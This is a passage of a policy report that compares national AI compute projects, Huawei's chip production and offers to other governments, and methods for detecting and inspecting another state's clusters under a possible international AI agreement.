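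| National AI computing center, South Korea | September 2024 | Bidder found October 2025 | Target 2028 (40 or more) | 15,000 at first | About ₩2.5tn | Samsung SDS consortium | Two failed tenders |
| Compute strategy, Canada | April 2024 | April 2024 | National supercomputer still planned | Not disclosed | C$2bn | Several | Split among three programs |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | January 2025 | January 2025 | By June 2026 (17 at most) | Over 4,000 Nvidia | $3.54bn listed | Oracle | None known |
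| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | Not disclosed | First part planned for 2026 (19 at most) | Nvidia, number not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | Waited for US licenses |
| Frontier, US | May 2019 | May 2019 | April 2023 (47) | About 38,000 AMD | $600m | Oak Ridge laboratory | Opened over a year after first planned |
| Aurora, US | April 2015 | April 2015, again 2019 | January 2025 (117) | About 64,000 Intel | Over $500m | Argonne laboratory | Redesigned after Intel canceled chip |

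The seven projects in service took 12, 17, 21, 39, 47, 47 and 117 months, a median of 39. With so few cases, the median depends heavily on which projects are included. Frontier, Aurora and India's older mission were mainly for scientific simulation, and their buyers ordered specialized equipment or tried to develop a domestic industry. Without those three, the median falls to 19 months. Adding the four unfinished projects with official target dates raises it to 30.

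The build time also depends on the starting date. JUPITER took about seven years counting from the 2018 strategy, but less than two counting from the contract. Overseers estimating how much warning they will get should probably count from the first public commitment to a particular machine, because earlier strategies often don't produce one.

The largest gap in this comparison is failed projects, because canceled supercomputers get less publicity than finished ones and may leave only a line in an old budget. Edinburgh's project is well documented because the university protested and the government reversed the cancellation. Many smaller projects have probably disappeared without a dispute. The chance that an announced machine opens within three or four years is therefore lower than these timelines suggest. Leaving out secret machines could bias the sample the other way, since a defense ministry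 can build faster by skipping public consultation and open bidding, and outsiders wouldn't know how long it took.

### Compared with private construction

xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, is the usual example of private speed. By the company's own count, it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024 and another 100,000 in the following 92. It used an empty appliance factory, and brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection, which led to a long dispute over air pollution permits. Isambard-AI's builders needed three times as long to install a twentieth as many chips, counted from the start of construction.

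But Colossus is an extreme case. OpenAI began construction on open land at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were running AI work about 15 months later, in September 2025. That was slower than Isambard-AI, though the site is far larger, and not much faster than JUPITER, which took 23 months from contract to inauguration. So governments don't seem especially slow at construction. They fall behind mainly in the years before it, because a group of public bodies would take a year or two to agree on an order that a company's executives can sign themselves.

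The frontier moves a long way in that time. When EuroHPC chose JUPITER's host in June 2022, the largest known training run was that of Google's PaLM, at about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. Shortly before the inauguration, xAI released Grok 4, which had taken 5×10^26, or 200 times as much. This agrees well with the general trend of fivefold growth a year:

5^(39 ÷ 12) ≈ 190

JUPITER partly kept up because its builders bought chips that were not yet on sale in 2022. But when it opened, it had only about an eighth as many chips as Colossus had by then. Colossus 2 now has more than 60 times JUPITER's computing capacity. If a government announces a machine sized to match the current frontier, the machine will be far behind by the time it opens, unless the government can keep enlarging the order.

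A delay matters much less for the fixed legal thresholds, because JUPITER could have reached them just as quickly after opening if it had opened two years later. The slow process helps an overseer concerned with these thresholds mainly by giving warning. Other governments knew about JUPITER for more than three years before it opened, which was ample time to negotiate access to its usage records. They would get much less notice of an upgrade to an existing machine, and almost none if a government took over a commercial data center on its territory.

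### Can a rich state in a hurry do better?

Most of these delays come from shared budgets, competitive tenders and elections. A wealthy state with few of these constraints might avoid the delays, and the Gulf monarchies are the obvious test cases.

Abu Dhabi's government cloud supports the objection. The emirate announced a digital strategy with a budget of 13 billion dirhams in January 2025. CNAS lists the same amount, $3.54 billion, as the cost of the cloud, so its figure probably covers the whole strategy and not just the computers. CNAS's data show the cloud in operation by June 2026, so it took at most 17 months, less than half the median. But the emirate moved this quickly by hiring Oracle, which already had a cloud region there, so the project is closer to India's rented chips than to JUPITER.

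Stargate UAE is a harder test because it needs a new campus. Its partners announced it in May 2025 and planned to open the first 200 megawatts of a gigawatt in 2026. That would power roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips, at a little under 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, on the assumptions used for JUPITER. If the partners keep to that schedule, they will have built a cluster several times as large as any European public machine in half the time JUPITER took. Money, land and a decisive government can shorten the stages that delayed Edinburgh and the gigafactories.

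The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed American permission to buy chips, despite their wealth and urgency. After the agreements of May 2025, G42 and HUMAIN waited six months for the Commerce Department to authorize their first large purchases. A government in a hurry can skip its own procedures, but it still needs US authorization as long as it buys American chips.

The Gulf projects also depend on foreign companies for more than chips. Oracle runs the Abu Dhabi cloud and is to operate Stargate UAE with OpenAI. A state that wanted the same speed without a foreign operator would need its own engineers to build and run a very large cluster. HUMAIN is the closest attempt. Isambard-AI shows that a public institution can build and run a cluster of about 5,000 chips in under two years, but no government in this comparison has yet done the same with 100,000.

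## National programs to build their own processors

National programs to build processors are the most serious challenge that sovereign compute poses to oversight. When a government builds its cluster with Nvidia chips, those chips can still be tracked, because the US government can set conditions on the sale and withhold the next delivery. If a government makes its own processors, it may avoid both controls, and outsiders would then have no sales records to show how many chips it has.

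Governments have tried to build their own computers since the 1960s, in some cases after the United States refused to sell them computers. Most got a working machine, and Japan and China each had the fastest in the world for a time, but almost all still needed foreign suppliers for something essential. Huawei has gone furthest toward a separate supply chain for AI chips, and in 2026 it offered its chips to other governments.

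### Where foreign suppliers keep control

Design is the easiest part of the chip supply chain for a country to do domestically. A company with a few hundred engineers can license a ready-made processor core from Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls, and design a chip around it. The engineers still need specialized design software, mostly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens in Germany. The US government cut off sales of this software to China for several weeks in 2025.

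AI developers also need software that lets them use the chip efficiently. Most write for Nvidia's system, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Poor software means that the same number of chips takes longer to reach a compute threshold, but it gives an overseer no information or power to intervene.

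Fabrication gives foreign governments much more control. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips, so a country without a leading-edge factory has to order from one of them. Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It has used these rules mainly against China, so a European chip for a European supercomputer would not normally need a license. But the manufacturer would still know how many wafers (the silicon discs chips are made on) the customer had ordered.

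That record would be valuable because the order could be very small. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, and perhaps 40 of them work. If the national chip were as fast as an H100, 80 wafers would supply the 3,200 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. TSMC processes more than a million wafers a month, so an outsider would not notice the order without seeing the company's records.

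TSMC's books are only useful if the company knows who its customers really are. In 2024, Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* puts Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, at more than 2.9 million. Each Huawei Ascend 910C processor contains two dies, so the stockpile was enough for over 1.4 million processors.

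An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and China's main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity.

Chipmaking equipment is the last link in the chain. The finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, uses an older type of machine and fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

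### Seven programs since the 1960s

The performance column compares each machine with the leading computers of its day. Budgets cover different things, from research grants to the whole cost of a supercomputer, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

| Program | Trigger | Budget | Time to first machine | Performance | Remaining foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul, France, 1966 | US refusal of computers for nuclear work; American takeover of Bull | Several hundred million francs over five years | 2–3 years | Mid-range, far below the fastest American machines | American designs and components |
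| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 | Ambition to overtake IBM | About ¥54bn | 2 years for a workstation, 10 for the full system | Ordinary workstations caught up | Low |
| PARAM, India, 1988 | US limits on the Cray sale | About ₹300m | 3 years | About one-twentieth of the fastest | British processors |
| K computer, Japan, 2006 | National science policy | About ¥110bn | 5 years | Fastest in the world | American instruction set; some foreign equipment |
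| Fugaku, Japan, 2014 | Replacement for K | About ¥130bn | 6 years | Fastest in the world | TSMC fabrication; Arm instruction set |
| Sunway TaihuLight, China, processor line from mid-2000s | Self-reliance policy; US license denials in 2015 | 1.8bn yuan for the machine | About 10 years, or 1 after the denials | Fastest in the world | Chipmaking equipment; factory never disclosed |
| European Processor Initiative, 2018 | Wish for independence | About €150m in two phases | Over 7 years | Not an AI chip | TSMC fabrication; Arm cores; imported memory |

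In the mid-1960s, the United States refused to license Control Data computers for France's nuclear weapons program. France responded with Plan Calcul, a plan for a national computer industry, and formed a company called CII to carry it out. CII first sold an American machine, the SDS Sigma 7, under its own name, then added its own Iris series. The plan did little for the weapons program that had helped prompt it, because CII's machines were mostly business computers and the company was only starting to sell its own designs when France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. In 1975, the government merged CII with the French arm of the American company Honeywell.

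Japan's Fifth Generation project had no such trigger. Its institute, ICOT, spent ten years developing computers for logical reasoning, which its planners expected to be the basis of artificial intelligence. Japanese companies could make the chips themselves, so foreign suppliers had little power over the project. ICOT delivered working parallel machines, but mass-produced American workstations improved so quickly that few people had reason to buy specialized hardware. A national AI chip could fail in the same way if AI methods changed while engineers were still designing it.

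India set up an institute, C-DAC, in 1988, a few months after accepting a smaller Cray supercomputer than it wanted. Within three years the institute had built the PARAM 8000 from transputers, British processors designed to work in groups. A version with 256 of them could perform about a billion operations per second, compared with 22 billion for the fastest Japanese machine. The engineers had avoided the need for an American supercomputer, but a foreign company could still have cut off their supply of processors.

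The two Japanese supercomputers show how fabrication became more concentrated. Fujitsu designed the processors for the K computer and made them in its own factory in Japan. By the time it built Fugaku, Fujitsu had stopped competing at the leading edge of chipmaking, so it designed the A64FX processor in Japan but had TSMC make it in Taiwan. Japan became more dependent on a foreign factory as its computers improved. RIKEN, the research institute that operates Fugaku, plans to combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia chips in its successor, mainly for AI.

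Europe has moved more slowly, although nobody refused to sell it computers. The European Processor Initiative's main product is Rhea1, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl. Planners first expected it in about 2021, but SiPearl sent the finished design to TSMC only in 2025, too late for JUPITER's inauguration. Europe budgeted only €150 million over two phases, about half the value of JUPITER's hardware contract. Even when Rhea1 arrives, Nvidia chips will do JUPITER's AI work.

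### Did refusals speed up domestic work?

The argument for this rests partly on timing. The French government approved Plan Calcul within a few months of the dispute over the Control Data machines, and India founded C-DAC five months after the Cray compromise. In 2015, the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China used the machine for nuclear weapons research. Fourteen months later, China unveiled TaihuLight, which had Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast.

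However, several of these efforts began before the refusal. French officials had been worried since 1964, when General Electric took control of Bull, the country's leading computer maker. An Indian aerospace laboratory had a small parallel computer running in 1986, while the Cray negotiations continued. TaihuLight's processor belongs to a line Chinese engineers had been developing for about ten years, and an earlier version had powered a supercomputer in Jinan since 2011. A new processor takes several years to design, so work on TaihuLight's must have been well advanced when the denials came. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on its restricted list.

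The upgrade to Tianhe-2 is a better test, because the refusal applied directly to that machine. Its operators replaced the Intel chips with a Chinese chip, the Matrix-2000, and finished in about 2018, two to three years later than planned. The refusal thus gave a domestic chip a customer it might not otherwise have had, but it also delayed the upgrade.

A refusal to sell a country chips probably affects its own chip program most through money and customers. China's national chip fund dates from 2014, but its third and largest round, of 344 billion yuan, came in 2024, after the United States had restricted sales of AI chips. Huawei now has a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026). Epoch AI sees a possible "flywheel" in which Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults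 in them, which helps Huawei improve the hardware and software.

The effect of an export refusal depends on what the supplier refuses to sell. France, India and China lost access to finished computers or processors but could still buy parts, licenses or chipmaking equipment elsewhere. Huawei has also lost access to leading factories, memory and lithography, and Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made its progress far harder, slower and more expensive. The evidence suggests that refusing finished chips gives domestic programs more money and customers, while refusing the means to make chips slows them. However, these cases can't show what would have happened without the refusals, and the Japanese and European programs show that governments will pursue their own processors even when suppliers haven't refused them.

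### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the Ascend 950. On paper, it performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend at the lower precision that both chips support for running models. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, joins up to 8,192 of them, whereas a standard Nvidia rack has 72.

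Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the share is only 6%.

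The memory determines how many chips Huawei can finish. The last column of the table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each type, converted using Epoch AI's method.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
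| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this computing power relies on foreign memory, and Huawei is expected to use up its stockpile in 2026. The 950PR is also poorly suited to training, since Huawei designed it for the stage in which a finished model processes a user's prompt. That would leave about 500,000 H100-equivalents suitable for large training runs.

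Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantities from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The exact mix of chips is also a guess. The total is better supported, since The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes a plan to roughly double production. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes". At 384 chips each, that would be about 384,000, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made around 610,000 of the 910C in 2025.

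*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. It estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower figure for finished chips, because both organizations regard memory as a tighter limit than factory capacity.

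With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia, but that year's production would approach the world's total stock of AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Offers to other governments

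Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, as Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. It had offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national project would use 3,000 Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using these chips might violate its export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

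The best-documented offer is the one Huawei made to Egypt's government in August 2026. Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 Ascend 950DT chips, or a similar top model, for training and another 600 chips for running finished models, and promised to build the data centers in 12 months. The training cluster would have about the computing power of 710 H100s and would need more than 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, so it would pose little problem for oversight by itself. The US State Department nevertheless began to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

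Malaysia's plans could lead to a much larger cluster. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, identified the chip as the older 910C and noted that the government had not announced a supplier. The number of chips was unclear. If a 910C costs about $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, a quarter of the budget would buy about 6,000. Based on their specifications, these would equal roughly 4,900 H100s and could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in two months. Even if weaker software halved their utilization, the run would take four months.

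Limited supply has held Huawei back at least as much as American pressure has. At its annual conference in September, the company admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). That month it also postponed a global rollout of its AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Each chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese companies, so the Chinese government would need a political reason to allow many exports.

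Renting out computing power avoids part of this problem, because Huawei keeps the chips. On November 30, 2026, it opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days. Earlier that month, a cluster worth about $150 million and built for foreign customers started running in a southern Chinese port city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). IT Reseller describes strong demand from Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, though much of that account comes from Huawei's chairman.

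A government that rents chips in China does not gain a sovereign machine, and it depends on Huawei much as Abu Dhabi depends on Oracle. American authorities would have no shipment to license and no operator to question. Chinese authorities could see who used the chips and for how long, so they could check customers and share the results if they were willing.

No government outside China is publicly known to operate a large, dedicated AI cluster built mainly on non-American chips. Japan's Fugaku comes closest, though it is a general scientific computer. Its 158,976 processors have a combined peak of about 2.15×10^18 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, Fugaku would take about four and a half months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would probably take much longer, because its processors and software are not designed for AI training. The best-known language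 model from Fugaku has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens. This took about 3×10^22 FLOP, less than one three-hundredth of the threshold.

### If a second supplier sells without tracking

If Huawei or another large supplier sold AI chips to many governments and kept no record that outsiders could see, an overseer would first lose track of how many AI chips each country had. It could still count a country's Nvidia chips, but a low count would no longer show that the country was unable to train a large model. A cluster capable of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need about 6,400 Ascend 950DTs, or 2% of Huawei's estimated output of that chip in 2026. A few sales of this size would make the count unreliable in several countries.

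The US government would then have less power to enforce its conditions on US chips, because losing future deliveries would do less harm to a state with another supplier. The loss would still matter, since Nvidia's chips are several times faster and work with better software.

Competition could also weaken the conditions before any buyer broke them. A government that dislikes location checks could ask Nvidia and Huawei for offers and choose the one with fewer demands. The Egyptian bid suggests how this might go, since Washington responded to the prospect of a Huawei sale by organizing an American one.

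Signal timing could track Huawei's chips if Huawei built a secure key into them and agreed to share the results. China might want this for its own reasons, such as stopping buyers from passing chips to its rivals. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip sold there, so agreement on a shared system seems unlikely any time soon.

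Oversight would remain effective much longer for frontier training runs than for runs at the legal thresholds. A single frontier run at 2026 scale takes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly all the training-suitable chips Huawei will make this year. China's own AI companies want those chips, so a country supplied only by Huawei could not assemble such a cluster soon.

Programs outside China remain easier to follow as long as fabrication stays concentrated. Japan, India, South Korea and the EU can design their own processors, but the best ones still require TSMC or one of its two rivals, memory from one of three companies and lithography machines from ASML. Authorities in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States could require those companies to record how many AI chips or wafers each customer receives. This registry would include national chips that Nvidia neither designed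 nor sold. It would need better customer checks than TSMC had when it sold wafers to Sophgo, and the United States would have less control than it has now because it would depend on the Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments.

China's factories are outside this system, though not fully independent of it. An overseer can estimate their output from the memory and equipment China buys, as Epoch AI does, but can't tell from a national estimate which government received 6,400 chips. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in the optimistic scenario, Huawei could have millions of chips to spare by 2030. Controls on memory and equipment give governments a few years to agree on a shared registry before that happens.

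## Detecting and inspecting another state's computers

Foreign officials cannot demand records from a ministry that runs its own cluster, but they can photograph the site from orbit, read what its operators publish and talk to its suppliers. They can judge the site's size fairly well this way but learn little about what it computes. They need the host state's consent to find that out, and most of the tools for checking a computation without exposing secrets do not exist yet.

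### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate a data center's capacity without the owner's help. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They buy existing images from commercial satellite companies and order new ones, so a government without spy satellites could do the same.

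The cooling equipment indicates the power supply, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using specifications for hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a cooling unit of a given type and size can remove. The rest is simple arithmetic:

power for the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same figure.

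Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The analysts tuned the cooling model to the cases they used to check it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. They once mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. An error of up to a factor of 1.4 is tolerable for oversight. If a cluster appears to need 90 days for a training run, an error within that range would put the true time between 64 and 126 days.

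A larger error can come from not knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025, so observers had 20 months' warning. The analysts took blurred fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars outside as signs that buildings were in use. By August 2026 they estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days on the usual assumptions.

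That figure assumes the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. The same power could run 85,000 Nvidia Blackwells at about 2 kilowatts each, equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s. Trade records can help reduce this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has.

Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. Clusters below that size can reach both legal thresholds, since performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 40 megawatts. Local building permits, which reveal much about American sites, are often unavailable abroad.

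Governments announce most of their computers. For the rest, suppliers may be a better source than satellites. For example, the developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Abilene site. Public tenders also help, unless the government exempts the purchase from tendering, as the UK did in Edinburgh. But even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a commercial data center, and a ministry would have less reason than a company to say who uses its computers.

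### China's unlisted supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It relies on operators to run a standard test called Linpack and submit the results. The list long worked as a voluntary declaration system for state-run machines, until China stopped submitting results for its best machines.

The first sign came in 2019, when China provisionally submitted two machines that would have ranked first and second, then withdrew them before publication, according to an HPCwire report cited by Data Center Dynamics. In March 2021, two newer Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, passed 10^18 operations per second on the Linpack test. No American machine did so officially until May 2022.

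The Next Platform, a trade site, heard about the results in April 2021 from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the engineers would get no recognition abroad. It took the site until late October to gather enough evidence to publish. In November, David Kahaner, who ran a program that follows Asian technology, gave more precise figures at a conference. He put OceanLight's peak at about 1.3×10^18 operations per second and Tianhe-3's at 1.7×10^18.

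OceanLight's own users soon provided better evidence. They wanted to compete for the Gordon Bell Prize, the most prestigious award for work done on a supercomputer, and had to describe the machine to do so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, reported a simulation on 107,520 Chinese-designed processors. They also gave the peak speed of one-third of a processor as 4.7×10^12 operations per second, which is enough to calculate the total:

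107,520 × 3 × 4.7×10^12 ≈ 1.5×10^18 operations per second

This is close to Kahaner's figure. With the less precise numbers that AI developers use, the simulation sustained 4.4×10^18 operations per second. If OceanLight could train an AI model at that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 26 days, though its modest memory would probably slow it down. At full speed, its operators could have completed about eight such runs in the seven months between the Linpack test and the first public report. There is no evidence that they did, but if they had, foreign governments relying on public sources would not have known in time to object.

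Outsiders never got complete information about the two machines. The Next Platform noted that the prize papers covered a "cherry-picked" set of applications, so they showed only part of the machines' work. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded TOP500, said he had received no test results for either machine, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Fudzilla, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Western academics studied papers and questioned Chinese colleagues at conferences. More than five years after the tests, neither machine has appeared on the TOP500 list. China had 134 systems on the list in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it had only 18 in November 2026, compared with 163 for the United States.

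China resumed in June 2026 with LineShine, at the national supercomputing center in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists a Linpack speed of 2.198×10^18 operations per second and a power use of 42.2 megawatts. Kahaner said in 2021 that Shenzhen planned a machine of about this speed for 2022, with a different processor. Either the plan changed or LineShine is a separate project.

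Operators can declare a machine without disclosing everything about it. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the operators did not state who made the processor or by what process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that one research firm attributes the design to Huawei and thinks SMIC probably manufactured the processor, but only because other factories seem ruled out.

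LineShine also shows a limit of counting AI chips. It has none, so a register of Nvidia and Ascend chips would not include it. Its general-purpose processors have built-in circuits for AI calculations, with a combined 16-bit peak of 11×10^18 operations per second, according to Dongarra. At 40% utilization, the machine could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than four weeks.

### What inspectors could check

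*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments play a major role in developing AI and that a well-resourced state might break an agreement. It examines how one country could confirm where another's chips are, whether they are being used for a large training run, and whether a model offered for testing is the real one.

To confirm where chips are, inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately. The survey favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and several sites can work together on one model. Inspectors would then compare their counts with a register of the chips each state had received.

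The survey proposes "compute accounting" to rule out a large training run. The operator records every job, inspectors verify as many of the records as they can, and the unverified time must be too short for a prohibited run. This is demanding when the compute limit is low. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 3% of a year on JUPITER, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the year. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99%. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, 92% would be enough for the H100 cluster.

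Verifying the records without reading a state's secret programs is difficult. Inspectors could rerun a sample of jobs in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists. They could also limit the network connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run finished models but cannot efficiently take part in a large training run. This would require physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to code.

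Software can also classify jobs from power use, network traffic and similar signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training when the operator cooperates. On a scientific computer where 10 of 1,000 jobs were AI training, software that misclassified 5% of each kind would flag about 59 jobs, and about 49 of those would be false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an uncooperative operator.

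The table combines the two works' assessments.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Number of chips, and that they stay in place | Physical | Possible now |
| Operator's usage records | Who used how many chip-hours | Records | Partly in use at cloud companies |
| Power monitoring | Rough level of activity | Electricity data | Possible now, but can't identify AI training alone |
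| Job classification | Whether a job resembles AI training | Live measurements | Possible now with a cooperative operator |
| Limits on network connections | That chips can't efficiently join a large run | Physical | Small changes to existing technology |
| Rerunning sample jobs | That the records are true | Code and data, in a trusted data center | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | Total operations performed | New or modified hardware | Needs research |

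Some inspection tools need no new technology. According to the survey, interviews and protection for whistleblowers should be effective for many kinds of claims, and the first news of China's unlisted machines came from a dissatisfied insider. Testing another country's model is harder. Some Nvidia chips can already restrict a computation to code that both sides have approved, which would let inspectors test a model without copying it. But the survey casts doubt on whether current chips are secure enough against a state, and the tests are still poor at measuring many important properties.

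*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes beyond verification and proposes making large training runs technically impossible. Each chip would have a built-in cap on operations or require a license to keep working. An international register would track chips from maker to user, and governments would limit how many chips factories produce. Export controls and some customer checks already exist, but hardware caps and a global register do not. The paper takes most of its eleven mechanisms from the verification survey, so it adds little independent evidence that they would work.

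The 2026 review finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. The verification survey gives a more optimistic estimate of under two years to develop and test one design, a secure processor added to existing chips. Huawei may be able to export chips in large numbers by 2030. A treaty signed before then would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors.

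### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Both proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies in more than 180 states. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and review camera footage. Inspectors could treat chips in much the same way. Chips have two advantages over nuclear material: they become outdated within a few years, and only a handful of factories make the best ones.

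The 2026 review also takes its security standard from the IAEA. No seal can stop a government from opening a container in its own country, but inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone has opened it. The review argues that chips need to reveal tampering rather than withstand it. This is a more realistic engineering goal, though it helps only if other states respond to evidence of tampering.

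The nuclear comparison is weaker when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. A given amount of highly enriched uranium is either enough for a bomb or not, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark. There is no equivalent threshold for chips, because a smaller cluster can complete the same training run if it has more time. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how the chips are used continuously, as well as count them.

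Inspectors of computers would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect, within about a month, the diversion of material that is ready for use in a weapon. JUPITER could perform 10^25 FLOP in 12 days, so inspectors who came monthly might discover a training run only after it had finished. They might miss it entirely, because a chip keeps no physical trace of past computations, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces years later. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it to other computers, so locking up the original cluster would not contain it.

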